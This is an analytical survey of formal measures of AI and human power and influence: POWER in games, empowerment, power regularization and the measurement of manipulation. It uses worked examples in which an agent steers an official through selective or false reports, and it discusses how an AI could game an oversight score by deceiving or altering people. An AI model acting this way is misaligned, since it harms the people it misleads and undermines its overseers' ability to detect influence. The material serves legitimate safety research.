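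In game theory, a player's *strategy* specifies what she would do in every situation she might face. The official's might be to grant nine in ten of her mentor's requests and no one else's. The mentor can get his way under this strategy, but a stranger would first have to change it, perhaps by spending months winning her confidence. Models of an adaptive person differ in whether they count the stranger's potential influence as well as the mentor's.

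### POWER with several players

midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extend POWER to games in which every player has goals. (Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner post under these names on the forum LessWrong.) Chance first gives each player a *type*, which fixes its goal. The players then choose their actions independently, and each gets a reward that depends on its own type and on everyone's actions. The POWER of player *i* is:

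POWER(*i*, σ) = E<sub>*t*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*, *a*, σ<sub>−*i*</sub>)]

Here *t* is the player's type, *a* is one of its actions, and σ<sub>−*i*</sub> lists the other players' strategies. The function *f*<sub>*i*</sub> gives the reward the player can expect from an action, given its uncertainty about the others' goals and any randomness in their play. POWER is therefore the best expected reward the player could get if the others kept to their strategies, averaged over the player's own possible goals.

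Turner had first considered defining power as what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right. The permit cases show one problem with it. An official who set out to thwart the agent would always choose the outcome it liked less, which is worth 1/3 on average under uniform rewards. The mentor and the stranger would both score 1/3, so the definition would miss the mentor's influence altogether. (If she always served the agent's goal instead, it would score 2/3.)

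Holding the official's actual strategy fixed gives the mentor a score of 0.65, the same as when the model treated her as part of the environment. The stranger scores 0.5, even if a month of flattery would make her defer to him too. A modeller could capture the stranger's influence by extending the game by a month and writing her strategy as "defer to anyone who has flattered me for long enough", but would already need to know that flattery works on her.

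### Why the players' POWERs add up to at least the constant

The main theorem of midco and TurnTrout concerns *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number *c*. Suppose the agent wants to slip an unsound project past the official. It can put the file in her morning pile or her afternoon pile, and she has time to check only one pile. The agent scores 1 if the project gets through, and the official scores 1 if she catches it, so *c* is 1.

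Say the agent uses the morning pile 80% of the time and she checks the morning pile 60% of the time. She catches the project with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, which is 0.56, and it gets through with probability 0.44. Both could do better. By always using the afternoon pile, the agent would succeed 60% of the time. By always checking the morning pile, she would catch 80% of its attempts. Their POWERs are therefore 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. (The example is not in the post.)

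The theorem states that the total can never be less than *c*, and that it equals *c* exactly when the players are at a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof takes four steps:

1. A player's actual expected reward is an average over the actions its strategy selects. POWER uses the best action instead. The best is at least as good as the average, so a player's POWER is at least its actual expected reward.
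2. Adding this up over all the players, their POWERs total at least as much as their actual expected rewards.
3. The rewards add up to *c* in every outcome, so the expected rewards also add up to *c*. The POWERs therefore total at least *c*.
4. The total equals *c* only if no player's POWER exceeds its actual expected reward. Each player is then already doing the best it can for each of its goals, which is what a Nash equilibrium means.

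In the example, the agent could gain 0.16 and the official 0.24, and these missed gains account for the extra 0.4. At the equilibrium, each side picks a pile by tossing a coin, so both have a POWER of 0.5 and the total is 1. The missed gains are larger in chess between two beginners, since a perfect player could beat either of them. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each beginner has a POWER of 1, although their actual rewards must add up to 0.

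midco and TurnTrout draw from this a general principle of *power-scarcity*: one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They have proved it only for constant-sum games, and say that for others it is a conjecture. The permit cases are not constant-sum. A truthful report raises the agent's POWER from 0.5 to 0.55 and also lets the official decide every project correctly, so neither gains at the other's expense.

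They also suggest that total POWER tends to fall as players improve. This holds if improving means becoming harder to exploit, but not if it means responding better to the other side's current behavior. Suppose the official notices the agent's habit and always checks the morning pile. She now catches 80% of its attempts instead of 56%, but the agent would succeed every time if it switched to the afternoon, so its POWER is now 1. Hers is still 0.8, so the total has risen from 1.4 to 1.8.

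The definition leaves out the agent's ability to persuade the official. If the agent could talk her into always checking the morning pile, it could raise its POWER from 0.6 to 1. Until it does so, the formula gives 0.6, whether or not it has that ability.

### Objections to the definition

In a comment on the post, the researcher Adam Shimi wrote that the theorem seemed obvious, since in such a game better play by one side leaves less for the others. Turner replied that it had surprised him, because he had expected the POWERs always to add up to the constant. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent results. On rereading, Shimi saw that POWER measures how well a player could do if everything else stayed fixed, not whether that player will win. This made him somewhat more enthusiastic, but he pointed out that much of the difficulty is hidden in the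 strategies, because somebody has to find out what the other players will do.

That is a serious objection for anyone who wants to measure influence over people. The theorem requires only that the official has some strategy, but an auditor has to know which one, because it determines whether the mentor scores 0.65 or 0.5.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER increases as everyone plays worse, which sounds as if the players would be better off being incompetent. He proposed "useful power", equal to a player's share of the total. Turner answered that this would make a varying quantity look constant and that the ordinary intuition is wrong here, but Kokotajlo was not persuaded.

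A share would be a poor measure of influence in any case, because it also changes with the agent's own carelessness. In the example with the two piles, the agent's share is 0.6/1.4, or 43%. If the agent chose its pile by coin toss instead, the official's POWER would fall to 0.5 and the agent's share would rise to 55%, although nothing about the official had changed. In chess scored 1 and −1, the total at equilibrium is 0, so the players' shares would be undefined.

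Turner has since added a different reservation on his website's copy of Stavrianos's post, where he warns against treating reward functions as goals. In his view, reward signals shape a system during training but do not show what goals the trained system has. The theorem still holds, since it is about games, but his warning is a reason not to assume that an average over reward functions is an average over the goals a trained system might have.

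*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, also by midco, measures how much a player's action matters to someone else's reward. IMPACT is how far the expected value of an outcome shifts with the action a player happens to take, while all strategies stay fixed. In one example, everyone tosses a coin and they all win if the number of heads is odd. Any single coin could change the result, but no player's coin has any IMPACT, because heads and tails leave the same chance of winning. An action that a player is certain to take has no IMPACT either, so a mentor who asks every day would score 0, as he did under the social-influence reward.

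### A human who learns first

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, let the person learn, but only before the AI does. For each of many randomly drawn goals, a simulated human learns the best strategy for a world in which the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze that strategy and train the AI to do as well as possible against it. They reason that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their strategies would seem fixed by comparison.

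The human's POWER follows the single-agent formula, but replaces the optimal value with the value the human gets by following the old strategy in a world the AI has since learned to exploit. The AI's POWER does use the AI's best strategy, given the human's. A game may have several Nash equilibria, and a definition based on equilibrium would have to choose one, which training in this order avoids.

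The first experiments used a three-by-three grid. The human and the AI could each stand on any square, including the same one, which gives 81 joint states. When the two had identical goals, they always received the same reward at the same time, so their POWER was necessarily identical in every state and the correlation between their POWERs was 1. The human's POWER was slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because an AI that shares the human's goals and has adapted to the human makes better use of a good position.

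When the agents' goals were independent, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, although neither had any reason to oppose the other's goals and they could not block each other. The researchers call this *instrumental misalignment by default*. They then mixed identical and independent goals in different proportions. The correlation between the goals had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between the POWERs rose to zero, though that threshold depends on how the goals are mixed.

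Harris and simonsdsuo then used a maze of 31 squares, still giving the agents independent goals. They varied the discount factor γ, which sets how far ahead the agents look, and whether both agents could occupy the same square.

| | Can share a square | Cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a square reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did better by keeping out of each other's way, but it increased conflict between far-sighted ones. The far-sighted AI scored highest when the human was in the maze's dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit.

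These correlations show whether the two agents tend to prefer opposite positions, not how much influence either has over what the other does. An AI that could exploit the human perfectly from anywhere would have the same POWER in every state, so the correlation would be undefined when the AI's influence was greatest. The experiments came close to this, since the AI's POWER often barely depended on where the human stood.

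The setup itself also produces some of the conflict. Each goal assigns a separate random reward to every joint state, so whenever the AI takes a step, the human faces a new set of rewards. It is as if the official had random preferences about which chair the agent sat in. People rarely care about everything others do, though they do care about some of it.

The AI's POWER counts its ability to steer the human by moving, because the human's frozen strategy responds to the AI's position. It does not count the ability to change that strategy, and the result depends heavily on what the human learned beforehand, as the permit case shows. Suppose the official learns how to treat an assistant's recommendations and then stops learning, and the assistant finds the best way to exploit her. The first two rows below show such an official, and the other two show one who knows what the assistant is doing.

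| What the official has learned | *p* | The assistant's POWER | Her correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations are random | 0 | 0.500 | 70 |
| Recommendations are truthful | 1 | 0.667 | 30 |
| The assistant follows a selective rule and can't depart from it | 0.6 | 0.600 | 70 |
| The assistant wants a grant and can say anything | 0 | 0.500 | 70 |

If she learned from random recommendations, she refuses everything. If she learned from truthful ones, she grants whatever the assistant recommends, so it recommends everything. These values come from applying the method to the permit case, and the last column assumes that the assistant wants a grant. The random assistant corresponds to the experiments. A modeller who followed them exactly would conclude that the assistant has no influence, while one who started from a truthful assistant would conclude that it controls the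 permit.

Harris and simonsdsuo report that in early tests the choice of this starting behaviour affected results fairly strongly, and they recommend studying it. They describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, far short of a comprehensive study. Real rewards are sparser than the uniform ones they used. Because the human never learns that the AI exists, the model is also of little use for studying two sides of similar ability who adapt to each other, such as evenly matched chess players.

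### Power as exposure to one hostile step

An official who can't predict how an assistant will behave might ask how much harm it could do her if it turned against her. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of agent *j* over agent *i* as the reward *i* would lose if *j* took the most harmful action available for one step and then went back to its usual strategy:

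power = *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(usual strategies) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*j* takes action *a* for one step)

*U*<sub>*i*</sub> is the total reward *i* can expect. Li and Dennis want teams of AI agents to avoid depending on any single member, because that member could develop a fault, be attacked or have its incentives change. They therefore have each agent maximize its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, where λ (lambda) sets how much weight the agent gives to limiting that power.

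Their *Attack-Defense* game shows the trade-off between payoff and exposure. Two players each choose X, Y or Z. If both choose X, each gets 3, but either could reduce the other to 0 by switching to Z. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other does. X is therefore worth 3 with an exposure of 3, which gives a score of 3 − 3λ, and Y is worth 2 with no exposure, which gives a score of 2. The player should choose Y when λ exceeds 1/3.

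The official faces the same choice if she can investigate projects herself. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, and investigating always gives her the right answer but reduces her payoff by 0.2. Relying on the agent gives her 1 if the report is true and 0 if it is false. She should rely on the agent if 1 − λ > 0.8, that is, if λ < 0.2.

Unusually, the person in this measure responds to the agent's power by limiting it. An official who starts investigating for herself reduces the agent's power over her to 0. But the calculation still holds everyone's strategies fixed while finding the most harmful step, and it counts only harm. The measure doesn't count an agent's ability to win the official's lasting trust as power until she relies on the agent.

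The results for the permit cases are not what an auditor would want. The truthful agent's power over the official is 1. The selective agent's is only 0.7, because she decides correctly 70% of the time when she follows it, and one hostile report can't take away more than that. A mentor who normally keeps quiet has a power of 0.36. She is right on 70 projects in 100 without him and would be right on 34 if he asked for a grant every time. But a mentor who already asks every time has a power of 0, because he has no way to make things worse. (Li and Dennis do not discuss such cases.)

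They accept something similar in their own example of a player whose every action is equally bad for another, which they count as no power because the harm is unavoidable. That makes sense for building reliable teams, because the most useful member is also the one whose failure would hurt the team most. But an auditor who ranked advisers this way would rank the honest one highest and the one already doing the most damage lowest.

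Considering only one-step deviations can also miss power that takes several steps to exercise. Suppose a permit requires two favourable reports. One false report does no harm if the agent's next report is truthful, so the agent's power starts at 0, even though two false reports would get an unsound project approved. Li and Dennis leave deviations of several steps to future work.

They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen based on the game *Overcooked*, where two agents make soup. Each agent has its own pot, and they share a nearer one that stands between them. They can make nine soups in the time available if one of them uses the shared pot, and eight if both keep to their own. But the other agent can ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient. Agents trained only on the task earned an average reward of 104.9, and the power over each of them was above 200. With λ at 0.25,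 one of the new training methods reduced the power to 86 and 77, but it also lowered the reward to 94.4.

In a second version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The same method reduced the average power over each agent from well over 100,000 to under 140, again with a loss of about a tenth of the reward. All of this power came from the ability to spoil something in a pot. The measure would give the same number if the harm came from a lie about the recipe, so it doesn't isolate influence through others' beliefs.

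The agents must also keep limiting their exposure after something has gone wrong. Li and Dennis show that if the penalty applied only at the start, agents would become more trusting after a betrayal, because their model would have allowed for only one hostile step, which would already have happened.

### Gaining by giving up options

A person who bargains may gain influence by having fewer options. Suppose a man wants a used car that is worth $10,000 to him, and the seller would accept $5,000 or more. They might settle at $7,500. But if he first binds himself to pay no more than $5,000, in a way the seller can verify, she must choose between $5,000 and no sale, so she takes the $5,000.

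Counting only prices in whole thousands, the buyer could at first have paid any of six prices or walked away. Now he can pay only one price or walk away, so he has two options instead of seven, but he saves $2,500.

POWER with the seller's strategy held fixed cannot explain why the buyer gains by binding himself. The formula takes the best available action, and binding himself only removes actions, so the best remaining action can't be better than before. If the seller will hold out for $7,500 whatever the buyer does, binding himself loses him a car he would otherwise have got. He gains only because binding himself changes her strategy. Transfer empowerment also treats the second agent's way of responding as fixed, so it has the same limitation unless the modeller lists the announcement among the buyer's actions and the seller responds to it.

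The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that much bargaining power comes from the ability to bind oneself. A negotiator whose instructions forbid him to concede may do better than one who is free to concede, provided the other side knows about the instructions in time.

The selective reporter in the permit case gains influence in the same way, because committing to a rule raises *p* from 0 to 0.6.

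Turner raised the problem himself when discussing multi-player POWER, using the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If you are convinced that I will tear off my steering wheel, you will swerve, and I benefit. Turner calls this coming first in "logical time", because you predict my choice and adapt to it even if I haven't acted yet. He considered the problem intriguing but outside the scope of the formalism, which he meant for studying competition over resources.

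Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver's POWER is therefore 3 if the other's strategy is to swerve and 1 if it is to go straight. The two outcomes in which only one driver swerves are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin, and both have a POWER of 1.5. The formula gives the right answer for each equilibrium, but it can't show which driver is able to choose among the three.

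### What a leader-follower model would add

Economists have a standard model for this. One player, the *leader*, commits to a strategy, and the *follower* learns of it and then responds in the way that is best for her. A version of POWER for the leader would be:

POWER<sub>leader</sub> = E<sub>*t*</sub>[max<sub>σ</sub> *r*(*t*, σ, BR(σ))]

Here σ is a strategy the leader could commit to, BR(σ) is the follower's best response to it, and *r* is the leader's expected reward. The follower's strategy now depends on the leader's. In Chicken the leader's value is 3, and the bound car buyer gets his price.

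The difference between this value and ordinary POWER measures how much an agent gains from being able to change the other side's strategy by committing itself. For the permit cases it looks like this (midco and TurnTrout do not propose the comparison):

| Case | Her strategy fixed | The agent can commit first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective report | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Mentor's request | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0 |
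| Promise kept | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Lever with *p* = 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

The lever always scores 0 in the last column, because a machine with a fixed mechanism doesn't react to announcements. The column therefore distinguishes the selective reporter from its lever, which POWER alone could not do. It doesn't distinguish people from machines in general, since a program that read the agent's rule and worked out whether to stamp would also score 0.1. The column captures influence over someone who reasons about the agent's strategy but misses influence over someone who obeys out of habit, which is why the mentor, to whom the official already defers, scores 0.

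A leader-follower model can also lower a score. An agent facing the official who checks the morning pile 60% of the time has a POWER of 0.6. Modelled as a leader, it could secure only 0.5, by committing to a coin toss, because the model's follower would exploit any other pattern. Committing first never gives a player more than its equilibrium reward in a two-player constant-sum game. The power-scarcity theorem is about constant-sum games, so in the two-player case the ability to commit gives no advantage, and we can learn little about bargaining from the theorem.

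The far-sighted AI in the maze suggests measuring this ability before the agent uses it. The AI has to stand at the mouth of the corridor to block it, which restricts its own movement, and it scored highest when it could still decide whether to do so. A car buyer who can bind himself but hasn't yet is in a similar position. If the modeller includes the announcement and the seller's reaction to it, POWER registers his influence before he commits. Afterwards, an average over many goals may well fall, because he can no longer raise his offer if, say, his old car breaks down and he needs another at once.

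The leader-follower model takes as given who commits first and whether the other side finds out in time, but these mostly determine the outcome of bargaining. If the seller had announced first that she would take no less than $10,000, the buyer would have had to pay it. If both bind themselves, there is no sale, just as two drivers in a game of chicken crash if both tear off their steering wheels. If an agent announces its binding rule after the official has left for the day, it gives up its freedom without influencing the official's decision.

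## Measuring the person's power instead of the agent's

The measures tested so far are based on what the agent can do. An auditor could instead check whether the official has lost power since the agent arrived. This might reveal harmful influence even if nobody knows how the agent caused the loss.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power can serve this purpose, although they designed it mainly as an objective for AI systems. They set it out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

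### Counting the goals a person can reach

A goal in this measure is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in, such as all those in which a project has its permit. The first step is to find her chance of attaining each goal:

*C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if state *s* satisfies goal *g*, and otherwise γ × E[*C*(*s*′, *g*)]

Here *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If events come to an end without satisfying the goal, *C* is 0. The AI system doesn't try to guess which goal she actually has, so the second step adds up her chances over every goal she might have:

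*I*(*s*) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*(*s*, *g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

Someone who can choose for certain between two goals has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose between four has 2. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliability, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. Suppose a person can only choose which of two coins to toss, and the coins lead to four different outcomes. She can give any one of the four a chance of 1/2, so with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, and she has 0 bits. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes whatever she does, she has −1 bits.

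The third step combines people:

*P*(*s*) = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*h*</sub> 2<sup>−ξ*I*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*)</sup>

The sum runs over every person *h*, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total protects the least powerful. With ξ at 1, two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the total stays below 0 however much power the other gains. With ξ at 2, if one of four people with 1 bit each drops to 0 bits, even unlimited gains by the other three could not make up for the loss. A last step combines these totals over time and across possible outcomes, and penalizes uneven results.

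### A person who makes mistakes

Plain empowerment takes the maximum over everything a person could do. Heitzig and Potham's measure instead needs a response model that covers every goal she might have. In their example of such a model, she sometimes acts out of habit or follows a social norm, whatever her goal is. Otherwise she tends to choose the option that serves her goal best, but makes mistakes at a rate set by a rationality parameter, β. Her beliefs about what other people will do guide her choices even if they are wrong, but her measured chance of success depends on what the others actually do.

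For a fully rational person making a single choice, with one goal for each outcome and ζ at 1, this measure is never lower than empowerment. The relationship breaks down once she makes mistakes. Suppose an assistant offers the official a menu on which each option leads to a different outcome, and β is 2, so that she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. With 6 options she picks the right one 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 20 she picks it 28% of the time and has only 0.65. Her empowerment would rise from 2.58 to 4.32 bits, because it doesn't allow for her getting lost in the menu. (These values come from applying a formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.)

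A person's measured power also depends on her beliefs about the AI system. The 2025 version assumes she expects the system to do the worst thing it hasn't bindingly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments, and they say it isn't meant to be realistic. An official who thought this way would ignore an assistant that was free to say anything. If the assistant bound itself to report truthfully, she could rely on its reports, and her measured power would rise. Plain empowerment would not increase because of this commitment.

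The result therefore depends on how accurate the model of the person is. Heitzig and Potham worry that convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the approach fail.

### The permit cases from her side

When the agent reports selectively, the official can still grant or refuse each permit. A count of her available actions therefore still gives two, and her empowerment over the permit is still 1 bit. It would be 1 bit even if the sensor also recorded whether each project was sound and she had a truthful report to act on, because she makes only one yes-or-no decision per project.

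Her own goal is to decide correctly. As before, her chance of doing so is 0.7 with no report or a selective one, and 1.0 with a truthful one.

To apply Heitzig and Potham's measure, suppose she might have any of four goals: always grant, always refuse, always decide correctly or always decide wrongly. The last column of the table gives her power over these four goals with ζ at 2 and no discounting. She makes no mistakes except through deference or misplaced trust. (Neither version of the paper discusses these cases.)

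| What happens | Grants per 100 projects | Chance of a right decision | Her empowerment over the permit | Her power over four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0.70 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Truthful report | 30 | 1.00 | 1 bit | 2.00 bits |
| Selective report | 60 | 0.70 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Agent recommends everything, and she believes it | 100 | 0.30 | 1 bit | 1.12 bits |
| Her old mentor asks every time | 90 | 0.34 | 1 bit | 0.69 bits |
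| She hands over the decision, and the agent grants everything | 100 | 0.30 | 0 bits | 0.66 bits |

Empowerment shows a loss of power only in the last row, where the person has given the decision away. The goal-based measures also show a loss in the cases of the lie and the mentor. They show the effect of deference even if the only possible goals are to grant a request and to refuse it. If the person wants to refuse but grants nine requests in ten out of habit, she gets her way one time in ten, and her power falls from 1 bit to 0.01 bits.

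These measures also distinguish informing from manipulating, which POWER and empowerment could not do. Truthful reporting raises the official's score and lying lowers it. But selective reporting gets the agent 60 grants instead of none without changing her score. An official who ignored the agent would also score 0.7, so the measure does not detect this influence.

The same failure occurs with other numbers. A rational listener who knows how the agent chooses its reports can always ignore them, so on average they can't make her worse off. A loss to her is evidence of misplaced trust or deference, and a skilled persuader who needs neither won't cause one. An auditor could instead use truthful reporting as the baseline, so that selective reporting counts as a loss of 0.3. But silence would then count as the same loss, and most people would want to treat an adviser who keeps quiet differently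 from one who steers her.

A measure of human power can also rise while an AI system's power rises faster. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a system that shares its research findings, but only the system understands some of them well enough to use them. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people are gaining power too.

The scores in the table depend on what the agent actually does. The official still scores 1.58 bits with a mentor who could get nine requests in ten approved but never makes one. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the model assume a small chance that the AI system will stop working or start minimizing human power. An official who trusted the system completely would then score lower than one who could manage without it, so the measure would count some influence that the system holds but hasn't used.

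Her measured power also depends on the list of goals. Suppose each goal is a single outcome, such as "sound and granted". She can reach that outcome 30% of the time by granting everything, and a truthful report can't improve on this, because only 30% of projects are sound. Her power is then 0.21 bits whether she gets no report, a selective one or a truthful one. The 2025 version rejects single-state goals as too specific for complex settings. The revised account offers them as a convenient choice for models shaped like a decision tree, because a free choice of goals is open to manipulation. The permit cases support the earlier view, because with goals this narrow, being well informed doesn't increase her measured power.

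### Helping one person at another's expense

Researchers have tried raising a person's power in simple simulations. In *AvE* (2020), blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid. An assistant could free her by moving blocks to increase her empowerment, even though it didn't know where she was heading. *AvE* estimated her empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories and counting the distinct states in which she and the blocks ended up.

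That grid contained only one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. In its test suite, Disempower-Grid, the user and the bystander each follow a planned path to a goal and get a reward for reaching it. Neither person's reward depends on the other's, so they have no built-in conflict. An assistant learns by trial and error to maximize the user's empowerment without knowing what either person wants.

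*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a revised version of the paper, describes four example grids. In one, the assistant can push and pull boxes next to it. The user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander starts with more empowerment and reward. The assistant learns to free the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the bystander in a hallway. Stepping aside would help the user just as much, and the assistant could pull the box back afterwards, but its objective gives it no reason to do either. As a result, the bystander loses both empowerment and reward.

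An assistant that could only push helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In the third grid, the assistant had no body and could move any box, and the bystander was harmed again. In the fourth, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do this increasingly often during training, although its objective concerned only the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried 110 variations of the push-and-pull grid with the goals and keys in different places. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it with the box. In a wider set of computer-generated environments, the bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of cases, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities.

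The revised paper includes a theorem about when this happens. It covers actions that raise the user's empowerment but lower the bystander's. If the assistant chooses such actions more often than some reference assistant would, the bystander loses at least the number of extra choices times the smallest loss from any one of them, minus any gains elsewhere. To use made-up numbers, five extra choices that each lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits would lower it by at least 1 bit in total if nothing offsets the loss. The theorem does little more than add up losses, but it shows that the assistant can disempower the bystander without having a hostile goal.

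One remedy is for the assistant to maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 variations where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's reward was significantly lower than with an assistant that served only the user. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on whose interests the assistant should serve, which the revised paper leaves open. The paper also notes that an assistant would need to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

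The official is in the bystander's position when an assistant works for the applicant. If she defers to the assistant as she does to her mentor, the assistant can raise the applicant's chance of a grant from 0 to 0.9, and the applicant's score doesn't reflect what the official loses. But the grid experiments don't test this kind of influence. They involve only boxes, blocked paths and freezing, and the assistant never tells anyone anything. The layouts also need a bottleneck that only one person or assistant can pass at a time.

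### Raising the score by changing the person

An AI system could also raise a person's measured power by altering the person. This objection came up in response to Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which argues that a safe AI system only has to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because power is useful for nearly any long-term goal.

A commenter couldn't see how the empowerment formula would distinguish between two cases. In the first, the system gathers resources on Monday and gives them to someone on Tuesday, which would be good. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing her into being more power-hungry, so that she gathers more resources herself from Tuesday on, which would be bad.

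Cannell replied that an AI system more capable than humans would almost by definition do better to generate wealth for her directly than to turn her into someone who could generate it. In the essay he adds that anyone computing a person's future empowerment must first identify that same person in the future, which assumes some continuity of identity. He accepts that people's minds could eventually become the limit on their power and that the system would then try to alter those minds, but he expects the changes to be mostly in people's long-term interest. He also says that early on the system could fairly easily influence people towards greater future empowerment by "using some clever words".

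His first reply works for wealth but not for decisions the person has to make herself. The official decides on permits, so her judgement is the obvious thing for the agent to change. Suppose the agent convinces her that every project deserves funding. She now achieves her new goal with probability 1.0 by granting everything, up from 0.7 for her old goal. Judged by her old goal, she is now right only 30% of the time. An auditor who measures success against what she currently wants would record the change as a gain. Continuity of identity doesn't help either, because she is plainly the same official.

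Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this problem by summing over all the goals she might have. Changing her actual goal doesn't affect the score, so the AI system gains nothing by changing it, but the measure doesn't discourage it either. The score does depend on her β, and Heitzig and Potham say that if β can vary between states, the system will have an incentive to choose states in which it is higher. With two options, raising β from 1 to 2 increases her power from 0.10 to 0.63 bits (this arithmetic is not in the paper). A course in clear thinking and a stimulant in her coffee would raise the score equally if they had the same effect on β.

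People also don't always want as much power as possible. Another commenter on the essay cited *AvE*, which tested a software copilot for landing a simulated spacecraft. A copilot that gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing limits where the craft can go next. Cannell answered that the game was too short for his argument to apply, and that a craft with limited fuel would have to land eventually. But he agreed that a system maximizing only her empowerment would always save and never spend on, say, a good meal. He would use learned human values for the short term, which is why his title includes "almost".

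### What people expect of each other

Heitzig and Potham concede that an AI system maximizing their measure might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make everyone less likely to reach their goals.

For example, suppose a project needs the signatures of two officials. Each is equally likely to want it or to want to block it, and would find it so embarrassing to sign alone that she signs only if she is sure the other will. With accurate beliefs, neither ever signs. Each can block the project but can't get it through, which gives her 0 bits of power. If the assistant falsely assures each of them that the other is certain to sign, an official who wants the project will sign and succeed half the time. Her power rises to 0.32 bits, so the measure rewards the lie. (The example is not theirs.)

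They suggest penalizing the system for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what its model predicts. The penalty would discourage the false assurance, but not a false claim about whether a project is sound. They aren't sure the manipulation would be undesirable, because the system would manipulate people only when doing so increased human power as they measure it.

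They also did not investigate how much people can affect one another's power and ability to attain their goals. Their framework can represent this, because a person's behaviour can depend on what others have already said or done. If a deputy followed the official's advice, the official would score higher on every goal that needs the deputy's signature, and the deputy might score lower, as the official did with her mentor. An AI system would then have to decide whether to strengthen or weaken that relationship. The formal results on how the system would behave don't show which it would choose, because each involves only one person.

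## Estimating influence for language-model agents and real people

The permit cases gave the values of *p*. To estimate *p* for a real assistant, an auditor has to measure how people respond to what it writes, and the result depends on when she measures and what she compares it with. If an official grants 60 of every 100 projects after reading an assistant's reports, the assistant may have a great deal of influence or none, depending on how many the official would have granted without the reports. A change of mind that shows up in a survey may also fade before the official decides.

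The auditor must also choose what counts as a response. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in belief separately from changes in behaviour, and distinguishes two kinds of belief change. If a person starts out neutral or on the model's side, the model can only strengthen her belief. If she starts out opposed, her belief can *flip* by crossing the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100. Because a flip either happens or doesn't, its frequency can serve as a probability, unlike an average shift of ten points. The study also tests flip cards designed to move people in a given direction. Comparing the model with the cards measures its effect beyond theirs, which could be much smaller than its effect compared with no message at all.

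### Empowerment from transcripts

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method for estimating empowerment from records of what an agent saw and did. EELMA first pairs one moment in a transcript with something the agent saw a random number of steps later. A pretrained language model then turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" produce nearly identical lists.

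A neural network then learns to pick the true later observation out of a line-up that also contains observations from other transcripts. It does this once knowing only what the agent saw at the starting moment, and once knowing the agent's action as well. If the action makes the true observation easier to pick out, it carried information about the future. The average difference between the two scores estimates:

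Effective empowerment = E<sub>*s*</sub>[I(*a*; *s*′ | *s*)]

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action the agent takes and *s*′ is the later state. Like the social-influence reward, the formula has no maximum over possible actions, so the mentor who asks every day would score 0 again. Transcripts are also observational data rather than interventions, so the clerk who "recommends" what the official has already decided could get a high score if the transcript doesn't show that he had heard her decision.

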